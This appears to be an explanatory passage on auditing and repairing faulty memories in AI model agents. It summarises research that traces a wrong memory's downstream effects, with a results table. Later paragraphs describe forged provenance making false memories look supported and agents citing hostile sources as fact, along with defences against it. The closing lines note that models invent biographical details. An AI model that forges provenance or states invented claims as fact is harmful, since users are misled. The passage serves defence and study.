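By the time an auditor finds the mistake about Lisbon, the assistant may have used it to give advice about the lease and written a new note that Priya needs a removal company. Rebuilding the original memory doesn't correct the advice or the note. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding and repairing such consequences.

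Their software uses the log to build a graph of which memories, claims and actions depended on which others. Starting from the faulty memory, it follows the graph forwards and marks everything that may be affected. It keeps anything that an unaffected source also supports. It then deletes the faulty memory, disables derived memories that have lost their support, and reruns the steps needed for a new answer.

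The researchers planted errors in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks and told every method which memories were faulty. After each repair, they asked the last question again to see whether the failure came back:

| Method | Answers repaired | Repaired answers that failed again | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories used in the answer | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
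| Have a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Follow the graph, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Follow the graph, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Simply deleting memories worked badly. The graph method repaired the most answers immediately, but many of its repairs didn't last, especially when the original problem was outdated information. It made lasting repairs in about 63% of cases, compared with 68% for the model's own judgement and 78% for the version that reran nearly everything. That version's extra model calls are probably worthwhile for an important error.

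The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. The software kept a memory if it found at least one trusted source behind it, and it kept 141 of the 143 that might have been affected. Under that rule, a note that "Priya leaves Berlin in May and is learning Portuguese" could survive because of e6. An auditor should label each claim in an affected memory separately instead of accepting the whole memory because part of it has support.

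The method also needs a log of which memories each step used, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing connections can hide affected items. It cannot undo everything that happened outside the software, so if the assistant has already cancelled Priya's lease, someone will have to contact the landlord.

### Gaps in the record

An unsupported claim may still be true. Priya could have mentioned May in a phone call that the system didn't record, or she could have had the relevant trace deleted. If the claim is important, the assistant can ask her, and her answer becomes a new raw trace.

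Tampering is harder to handle because a false entry in the record can make a false memory look well supported. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that if someone can forge provenance, an agent may cite an unverified or hostile source as established fact. A hash chain protects existing entries only if the operator keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere an attacker can't reach. *Always-On Agents* describes another safeguard, MemLineage, which records how each memory was derived and refuses actions that trace back to untrusted external sources.

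An auditor can apply the same labels to the assistant's answers, checking each answer against the record as it stood when the assistant gave it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may claim, points out that a model can invent biographical details even when the memory store contains no errors.
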